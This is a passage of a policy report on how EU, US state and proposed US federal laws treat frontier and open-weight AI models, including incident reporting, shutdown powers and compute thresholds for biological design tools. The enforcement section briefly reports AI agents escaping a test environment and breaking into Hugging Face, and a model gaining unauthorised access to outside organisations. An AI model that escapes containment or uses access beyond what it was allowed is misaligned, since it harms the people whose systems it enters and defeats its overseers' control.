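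Signatories write a framework that describes how they will assess and control systemic risk. They divide risks into tiers, state which safeguards each tier needs, and estimate when one of their models will first reach a higher tier. Signatories set these thresholds themselves, although the law uses compute to determine who must set them. Unlike a purely voluntary framework, the framework must be state of the art, and the AI Office sees the unredacted version.

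The Code lists specified systemic risks that signatories must consider for every model, whatever else they find. The list includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, so a provider must consider biological risk even if it built its model for, say, programming. The Code does not itself set a limit on how much help with biology is too much. It encourages targeted safeguards that reduce biosecurity risk without unduly weakening a model's usefulness in medicine, and acknowledges that these take more technical effort.

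The Code also partly covers models that become more capable when given more computing power at the time of use. Signatories should assess a model together with the software and computing resources that users can reasonably be expected to give it. Testing the model alone with little computing power would not meet that standard if users will predictably run it for longer.

### From the first notice to the years after release

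Mistral, a French company, gives a figure of 49 billion active parameters for its Large 4 model. That makes a convenient example. Putting the active parameters into the usual formula and setting the total equal to the threshold gives

D = 10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) ≈ 3.4 × 10^13

so a model of this size crosses the line at about 34 trillion training tokens. Whether Large 4 itself is above it depends on its real token count, which a reader would have to look up, and on how much compute went into later training.

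Suppose instead that a provider plans to train an open-weight model of the same size on 36 trillion tokens, using about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It has signed the Code, settles its plans on 1 February 2027, and wants to publish the weights on 1 September.

| Date | What the provider must do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 February 2027 | Notify the Commission, with the compute estimate and the method behind it | Article 52 |
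| By 15 March, if it gave notice on the last day | Confirm its safety framework | Code |
| Within five business days of that | Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Code |
| During training | Run lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as a given amount of compute | Code |
| Before 1 September | Complete a full assessment of systemic risks, and add safeguards and reassess if the risks are unacceptable | Article 55 and Code |
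| From 1 September | Keep assessing and reducing risks, monitor the model and report serious incidents | Article 55 and Code |
| By 1 September 2028 | Review whether the framework is still adequate and whether it has been followed | Code |

Publishing the weights on a download site counts as placing the model on the market, even if the download is free. The company that developed and uploaded the model remains the provider, and the download site does not take over its duties. A company that later modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change is large. The guidelines set a rough threshold of a modification that uses a third of the original training compute.

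The assessment before release matters most for an open-weight model, because it is the provider's last chance to keep the weights private. Under the Code, a signatory that finds the risks unacceptable must add safeguards and assess them again. If the risks would be acceptable only with safeguards that users can remove after download, the provider doesn't seem able to publish the weights and keep its commitments. The Code can have this effect without banning open release. But the provider decides what is acceptable using its own criteria, so a lenient provider could reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

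### After the weights are public

The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run and to include its availability and use on the market. It counts later versions that the same provider develops from that run as the same model. The provider must assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life, and the Act applies however the model is distributed, so the provider still has duties after it releases the weights.

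Security is the clear exception, because the Code requires signatories to protect a model against theft and unauthorised release only until they make the weights publicly available or securely delete them. A model is also exempt before then if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. Both rules make sense, since nobody needs to steal a model when they can download it or a more capable one. But under the second rule, one developer's decision to publish lowers the security duties of every other developer with a weaker model, including those that never meant to publish.

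Samwald and colleagues list monitoring after release among the things signatories do throughout a model's lifecycle, and the findings feed back into the risk assessment. The provider must also take account of incidents involving similar models. The provider of a downloadable model has no logs of other people's use and must rely mainly on what those users report or publish, so it may monitor diligently and still miss most misuse.

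The Code also requires a signatory to review its framework early if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. One example the Code gives is that safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. The provider of an open-weight model can foresee this from the first day, because someone will probably publish a version with the refusals removed. A careful provider would plan for this in its original assessment, while one that had relied on refusals would soon have to send the AI Office a revised framework.

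Deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories have two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure, for example, and must keep records of their safety work for at least ten years. The Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, including theft of the weights or a model copying its own weights out. An open-weight provider can still report harm done with its model, but often learns of it only from victims, researchers or the press.

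### Which open-weight developers have signed

Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code, according to Arab48. Mistral is the best known of the five for open weights, though OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have also released some open-weight models. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, as PPC Land reported. It was then the most prominent American developer of open models. Meta still owes the same duties under Article 55 for any model in the class, but it has to find its own way to show that it meets them.

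Refusing to sign the Code may still matter in practice, because the four-week deadline for a framework and the annual review are commitments under the Code, not requirements of the Act. A non-signatory could argue that another schedule is adequate, and the Commission would then have to show why it isn't.

### Powers since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, request corrective measures and impose fines. Open-weight models should be easy to evaluate, because the AI Office can download the weights without the provider's help.

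The European Commission's strongest power is in Article 93. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, though a recall probably cannot reach copies that people have already downloaded. The Commission may also request safeguards, but only after its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for a recall. Before the Commission requests any of these measures, the AI Office can hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can legally bind the provider to promises it offers in those talks. A provider that ignores a requested measure risks a fine.

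Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a laboratory with a turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined 30% of it. Fines that large could deter the smaller companies that release open weights, if the Commission can collect them.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats a provider's later versions as the same model, so an updated version of an old model may also have the later deadline. This deadline could apply to many open-weight models that people still download.

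So far, the Commission has mainly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked leading developers about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries or taken part in informal talks.

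Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the more than 30 that received the Commission's requests, and that the requests were about safety and security. Mondaq's account is more detailed and seems more likely to be right. If it is, the Commission may have asked Chinese developers, who make several of the strongest open-weight models, only about their data.

The safety questions have focused on OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly sell hosted access. Over the summer, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act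 applies to these cases. It may not apply because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or development before they reach the market. However, the Commission's view that a model's life starts with pre-training supports applying it.

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If that is true of companies that run the models on their own servers, incident reporting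 will be much less complete for models that run on other people's servers.

Virkkunen has also warned that highly capable models might one day help someone develop biological weapons, though she said the current risks were mainly in cybersecurity, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She said requests for information are always the first step and that formal investigations can follow. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or requested a recall under the new powers.

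## What do American state laws and the bills in Congress require?

The United States has no federal law that imposes duties on AI developers above a capability threshold. California has had such a law since 1 January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois legislature passed another in May 2026. There are at least six competing federal proposals, and for now the White House relies mostly on voluntary commitments. The state laws require developers to write plans, publish reports and disclose incidents, but let them decide whether to release a model. Most of the federal proposals would let the government block a release.

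### State laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The total includes fine-tuning and other later training by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

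The law targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count.

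Most of the duties apply only to large developers. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The main duties of smaller frontier developers are to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new model, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A small developer's transparency report can be limited to basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

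California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller developer that publishes no report breaks the law without risking that fine.

Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it under SB 53, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The law has no open-source exemption like the EU's. However, the developer can publish its transparency report at the same time as the weights, so state officials may first learn of an open-weight model when people are already downloading it.

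New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect, bringing it close to California's law. The two laws share thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and have much the same definitions of catastrophic risk and deployment. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, the part most likely to have stopped an open release.

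Illinois's SB 315 is the nation's strongest AI safety law, according to Ars Technica's *Trump loses more control over AI regulation as Illinois passes landmark law* (2026). It requires the largest AI firms to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Its main addition to what California and New York require is an annual report on the results of independent safety testing. Governor J.B. Pritzker had not signed the bill when Ars Technica reported its passage in May. By the summer, though, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill listed SB 315 among the state statutes that the federal bill was meant to displace.

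### A large open model from a small firm

The heaviest duties in California and New York apply only when both the model and the firm are large, so a small developer can publish a very large model without facing most of them.

Suppose a start-up earns $40 million a year, spends $250 million a year on AI, and trains an open-weight model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million per 10^26 FLOP, the hardware for the final training run would cost about $105 million. The model exceeds the compute threshold, but the firm's revenue is far below the $500 million threshold. In California, the firm must publish a basic transparency report and disclose serious incidents. The law doesn't require it to have a safety framework or to test, before it publishes the weights, whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

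Open-weight developers are particularly likely to be in this position because they give their models away instead of charging for access. The exemption doesn't help companies such as Meta and Amazon, which can fund open models from their other businesses, because the law counts all of a company's revenue, including what it earns outside AI.

Other open models are exempt because they fall below the compute threshold. By Epoch AI's estimate, training Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the model would not trigger any of California's duties, whatever its developer's revenue. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

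### California's recommendations

On 18 November 2026, Newsom published recommendations for a stronger law, with advice from a group of experts under an executive order he issued in September. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

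These recommendations would not bind anyone unless the legislature passed them. But the state already has part of a system for independent testing. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. In his executive order, he told state agencies to carry out both laws quickly.

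The recommendations address a weakness in SB 53, which lets a developer comply by following a lenient framework it wrote itself. If the legislature takes "all AI companies" literally, the new standards would also cover the start-up in the example. The shutdown protocol would work less well for open-weight models because it cannot shut down downloaded copies.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which began as part of a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published that draft in June 2026. It was nearly 270 pages long, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that it would have required developers to publish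 safety frameworks and submit to outside audits. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says this clause revived the argument in Congress over state powers.

Obernolte introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), adopts the compute threshold and much of the wording of California's law, and divides developers into three tiers. Developers in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

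| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report by the time of each deployment; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register with the Department of Commerce; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
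| Very large frontier developer | The same, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Have a licensed outside body assess, at least every six months, whether its precautions are adequate |

The start-up from the earlier example would be in the lowest tier. Over 36 months it earns $120 million, more than enough for the middle tier, but its $750 million of AI spending is too low. Its transparency report must include any assessment of catastrophic risk made under its safety framework, but it doesn't need a framework, so it may have no assessment to include. It would be worse off than under SB 53 in one respect, because the bill's fines of up to $1 million a day per violation apply to frontier developers of every size.

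Assessments in the top tier go beyond checking whether the developer has kept its promises. The outside body must judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and recommend changes if they don't. The developer then has 14 days to say how it has responded or plans to respond. But the July text sets no fine for a bad assessment itself. If the developer does too little, the government's main recourse is an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk.

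### Open weights under the FRONTIER Act

Two definitions in the FRONTIER Act cover the publication of weights. The Act defines deployment almost exactly as SB 53 does, so a new open-weight model needs a transparency report. It also gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, provided the change is significant enough to call for a new risk assessment. If so, a company that had sold hosted access to a model for a year would need a second report when it published the weights. This is sensible because the hosted version may have been safe only because of the company's filters and account bans.

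As in California, the report can come out at the same time as the weights. This matters little for a hosted model, because the government can read the report and order changes a week later. But the government has to act on an open-weight model before the weights are published, and the bill doesn't guarantee it any notice from developers in the lowest tier. An outside assessor would probably know of a very large developer's plans in advance, but few small open-weight developers would have an assessor.

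After release, developers would still have to report incidents, and large ones would still have to follow their frameworks and undergo audits. The security measures in those frameworks need only protect weights that are not public, as under the EU's Code of Practice. A large developer must keep each full audit report for as long as its model is deployed, plus five years. It is unclear when that period would end for an open-weight model, because other people can keep sharing copies after the developer takes down its own download page.

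The bill's definition of catastrophic risk poses another problem for open models. It uses the same figures as California's, 50 people or $1 billion, but its weapons provision covers only "assistance that is not publicly available". A developer could argue that any help an existing open-weight model gives is already public, so a new model that gives the same help creates no catastrophic risk. A separate exclusion for public information supports the opposite reading, because it applies only when people can get the information from something other than a general-purpose AI model. A court would have to reconcile the two provisions, and if it accepted the developer's argument, every dangerous open release would reduce what later developers had to guard against.

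### Emergency orders and fixed thresholds

Under the July text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This power covers developers in all three tiers, so it would reach the start-up. The procedure has two stages:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding, takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must normally hear the developer first, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
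- A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

A developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order. Except for constitutional challenges, it can go to court only after a final order, and then only in Washington, D.C. Disobeying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison.

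Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers models made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the original, and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. Someone unconnected to them who had already downloaded and altered the weights seems free to carry on, even though the order covers the altered model.

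The bill lets the new Under Secretary for AI Security raise the compute threshold but not lower it. At least every two years, the official must review whether an increase is warranted, taking into account advances in training efficiency. Yet those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, because equally capable models can then be trained with less compute. Under the July text, no regulation could extend the law to models that fall below the threshold for this reason. The rule protects small developers from expanding regulation, but it also leaves out some of the models the bill is meant to cover.

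### The fight over state law

The July bill would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the kind of law it means. State attorneys general who opted in to receive the reports could instead sue to enforce the federal duties.

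This clause would block California's November recommendation for mandatory independent testing, which falls squarely within the second area. The recommended power to order emergency shutdowns doesn't obviously belong to any of the three areas, so California might keep it. The bill makes the Secretary's emergency orders the only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but this limit applies to federal officials, including the president, and not to the states.

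Trahan has since changed her position on state law. On 19 November, she released a summary of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that Obernolte is still discussing the revised bill with her but has not formally joined it. They call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three leading bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

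### Bills that require tests or approval first

The other two leading bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would involve the government before a model's release. That works better for open-weight models than a power to intervene afterwards.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. It is also the first to address the pace of AI development directly, since CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight.

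The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes legislation that would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The sponsors also promise incident reporting, civil penalties and room for stronger state laws.

Hashim and colleagues see delay as the draft's biggest problem. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If open-weight models stay three to seven months behind the best closed models, they will match today's best closed models roughly a year before the tests become compulsory.

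Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing, as in the FRONTIER Act. That bill would let a developer publish a model unless the Secretary finds an imminent danger, whereas under a licensing system the developer has to wait until the regulator is satisfied. Licensing is safer for releases that nobody can reverse, but it could hold up harmless models if the regulator is slow or asks for proof that no test can provide.

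An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), takes a similar approach with a simpler trigger. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, potentially including the weights. They could not deploy a system without complying, and would face penalties of at least $1 million for each day of violation.

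S. 2938 has no revenue or spending test to exempt small firms, so the start-up would owe the same duties as OpenAI. The bill defines deployment as giving people access to the system outside the developer's custody, which includes publishing the weights. It does not cover efficient models trained with less than 10^26 operations unless the Secretary of Energy widens the definition by regulation.

### Bills limited to the biggest companies

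Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, coverage has two conditions: the computing used to train the system must have cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

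Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems, and they would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

The revenue condition excludes most open-weight developers. The start-up might meet the $100 million cost condition, but it earns only $40 million a year in total. Even a popular open model may earn its developer little, because users can run it themselves or pay someone else to host it. A cloud company that made $500 million by hosting the model might count as a covered operator, and it could at least switch off its own service.

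The bill also has a gap unrelated to open weights, and might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. That incident began in an internal test of an unreleased model, but the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico made public on 16 October. If it follows the company's earlier policy framework, it would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. Because meeting either threshold would be enough, the bill would cover a rich laboratory that gives its models away, but would still exempt a start-up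 below both thresholds.

The duties in Anthropic's draft resemble those in the FRONTIER Act: testing, safety plans, public reports on new models, incident reports and regular reviews by outside evaluators. The draft's power to block models is narrower. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the draft would override some state laws.

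Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", but he too thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both the draft and the July version of the FRONTIER Act make one procedure exclusive, so the difference in strength comes from when a judge gets involved. The Secretary could issue an order under the FRONTIER Act and defend it later, while under Anthropic's draft a judge has to agree first. Prior review protects companies from arbitrary orders, but a few days in court could make an order too late to stop a release of open weights.

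Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed more than the company's draft contains. On 30 November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments before training and independent safety tests, and would let the government block models that fail. He also suggested a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use powerful new models to build their successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

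### The federal proposals compared

None of these proposals is law. The table gives the July text of the FRONTIER Act because the revision mainly changes the bill's effect on the states.

| Proposal and status | Trigger | Who is bound | Open release | Duties after release | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925: bill | More than 10^26 operations | Every frontier developer, with heavier duties for bigger spenders | Counts as deployment; needs a public report by the same moment | Incident reports; also audits and assessments for bigger firms | Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent and catastrophic |
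| SAFE AI Act: discussion draft | A frontier model | Frontier developers | Government tests before outside deployment | Incident reports; liability for unintended actions | Commerce Secretary, before release or in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act: bill | An advanced model | Developers seeking to release one | Needs approval, like other releases | Oversight by a new regulator in Commerce | The regulator, by withholding approval |
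| Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938: bill | More than 10^26 operations | Developers of any size | Counts as deployment; forbidden without compliance | Information on request | Automatic ban for developers that don't comply |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917: bill | Over $100 million in training compute and at least $500 million in yearly revenue from the system | Operators that offer the system to others | Usually exempt, for lack of revenue | Incident reports within 15 days; ability to shut down | Homeland Security, by slowdown or shutdown order |
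| Anthropic's draft: private proposal | A very large model, plus AI revenue or research spending | The largest developers | Blocked only on the same narrow grounds as other releases | Incident reports; regular outside evaluation | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |

Most of these proposals exclude developers whose models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so none of them would clearly have covered Kimi K2.5. For models above that threshold, the proposals differ most in how they treat small firms and in whether the government must act before release. S. 2938 does best on both points, but it has not become law after more than a year.

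### Chances of passage

Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants his bill passed before then. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Even with those large majorities, Democrats would have to win over four Republicans in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that might hold back the AI industry. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, or up to 31 and 11 more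 than the Democrats have.

A bill with Republican sponsors therefore has an advantage, and the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three leading bills with a Republican sponsor. John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, has also been drafting a bill on catastrophic risks with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Congress seems more likely to pass a law in 2027 than it did a year earlier, but a new regulator would then need months to write its rules.

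### Voluntary federal arrangements

The Trump administration has wavered over whether to vet models itself. In late May 2026, the president abruptly cancelled a plan that would have given the government power to examine frontier models, Ars Technica reported. On 2 June he signed an executive order that asked developers for early access to their models and directed federal agencies to counter cybersecurity threats from AI. An executive order cannot by itself create a statutory duty for developers to hand over their models.

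In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. It calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety and does not rule out later regulation. AP describes it as voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. A company that misses the deadline would break a commitment or displease the White House, but Congress has passed no frontier AI statute under which it could be fined.

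Companies may have less choice in practice than the word "voluntary" implies. In June the administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Hashim and colleagues say Schiff's licensing bill would essentially formalize how the administration already operates, which supports ARI's claim that officials regularly prevent releases. Such pressure works best on companies that have government contracts, want to stay on good terms with Washington, or run their models on servers they can switch off. It is less effective against a developer that has already published its weights and has not signed any agreement.

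## Do the thresholds catch biological design tools?

The thresholds in force do not seem to cover any biological design tool. The largest tools took about 1 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and no more than a fortieth of the 10^26 in American state laws. Those laws also apply only to general-purpose models, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude most models that work with proteins or DNA instead of human language. The United States had a much lower threshold for biological models from October 2023 to January 2025, but no law appears to have replaced it.

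### The compute of the largest models

ESM3 is one of the largest protein models. It represents a protein as a sequence of amino acids, as a three-dimensional structure, and as keywords for what the protein does. During training, it learned to predict hidden parts of these descriptions, so a scientist can supply the features they want and have the model fill in the rest. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) used it to design a glowing protein only 58% identical to its closest known relative. They report that the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

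Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, works with DNA. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* puts its training data at over 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, so if each nucleotide counts as one token, the usual formula gives

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The table compares both models, the small version of ESM3 and two older protein models with the three thresholds. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* gives the figure for xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese model from 2023. The figure for RoseTTAFold, the folding model that cost about $10,000 to train, comes from Moulange and colleagues.

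| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Against 10^23 | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | About 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times above | 4.5 times below | 45 times below |
| ESM3, 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times above | 9 times below | 93 times below |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | About 6 × 10^23 | 6 times above | 17 times below | 170 times below |
| ESM3, 1.4 billion | About 6.5 × 10^21 for each pass over the data | 15 times below | 1,500 times below | 15,000 times below |
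| RoseTTAFold | At most 3.7 × 10^20 | 270 times below | 27,000 times below | 270,000 times below |

The figure for the small ESM3 is calculated from its size and the 771 billion tokens in its training data. The model would need more than 15 passes over that data to reach 10^23, while the large version made only two or three by the same formula. The small version is the only one whose weights anyone can download. A threshold of 10^23 would therefore catch the version that users can reach only through a hosted service with safety filters, and very probably miss the open one.

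That is less perverse than it sounds, because the open version is also weaker. Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers' own account, reports that the ability to solve hard design problems emerges with scale. Evo 2 is an exception, because it is well above 10^23 and the Arc Institute has published its weights, code and training data.

Epoch AI found that the top protein language models, such as the ESM family, use about ten times as much compute as specialised tools such as AlphaFold. A specialised tool could do one dangerous thing well and still fall far below a compute threshold that a broad, mostly harmless model exceeds.

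Biological models may not reach the existing thresholds soon either. In early 2024, Epoch AI found that their training compute had increased eight- to tenfold a year over six years. At that rate, the successors of ESM3 would have crossed 10^25 in about a year. But Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025) that growth had slowed after 2021. The largest training compute figure in Epoch AI's 2026 survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, is still about 10^24. Epoch thinks that the supply and quality of data now limit these models more than compute does. If so, the models can become more capable without getting much closer to a legal threshold.

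### The American line at 10^23

President Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for any model and 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". When Epoch AI checked nearly a hundred biological models against the lower threshold, only xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded it, though more than a dozen others came within a factor of ten. The lower threshold was therefore a reasonable guess at where the frontier would be a year or two later, and ESM3 and Evo 2 have since passed it.

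The lower threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data, so it could miss models trained on a mix of biological data and text. Galactica-120B, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations, used protein and gene databases as well as text. Epoch thought it probably fell outside the lower threshold because most of its data was text. The training data for a model trained with 10^25 operations could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences and still be mostly text. Its developer would not have had to report it, even though it might match or outperform smaller biological models that the order covered.

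The reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the order. Neither the state laws nor the federal bills that state a compute threshold set a separate, lower one for biological models. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, reports that in May 2024 the White House science office also recommended oversight of computational models that could help design dangerous agents, but the recommendation did not require anyone to report anything.

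The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan warns that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", as quoted in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*.

### ESM3 under the EU AI Act

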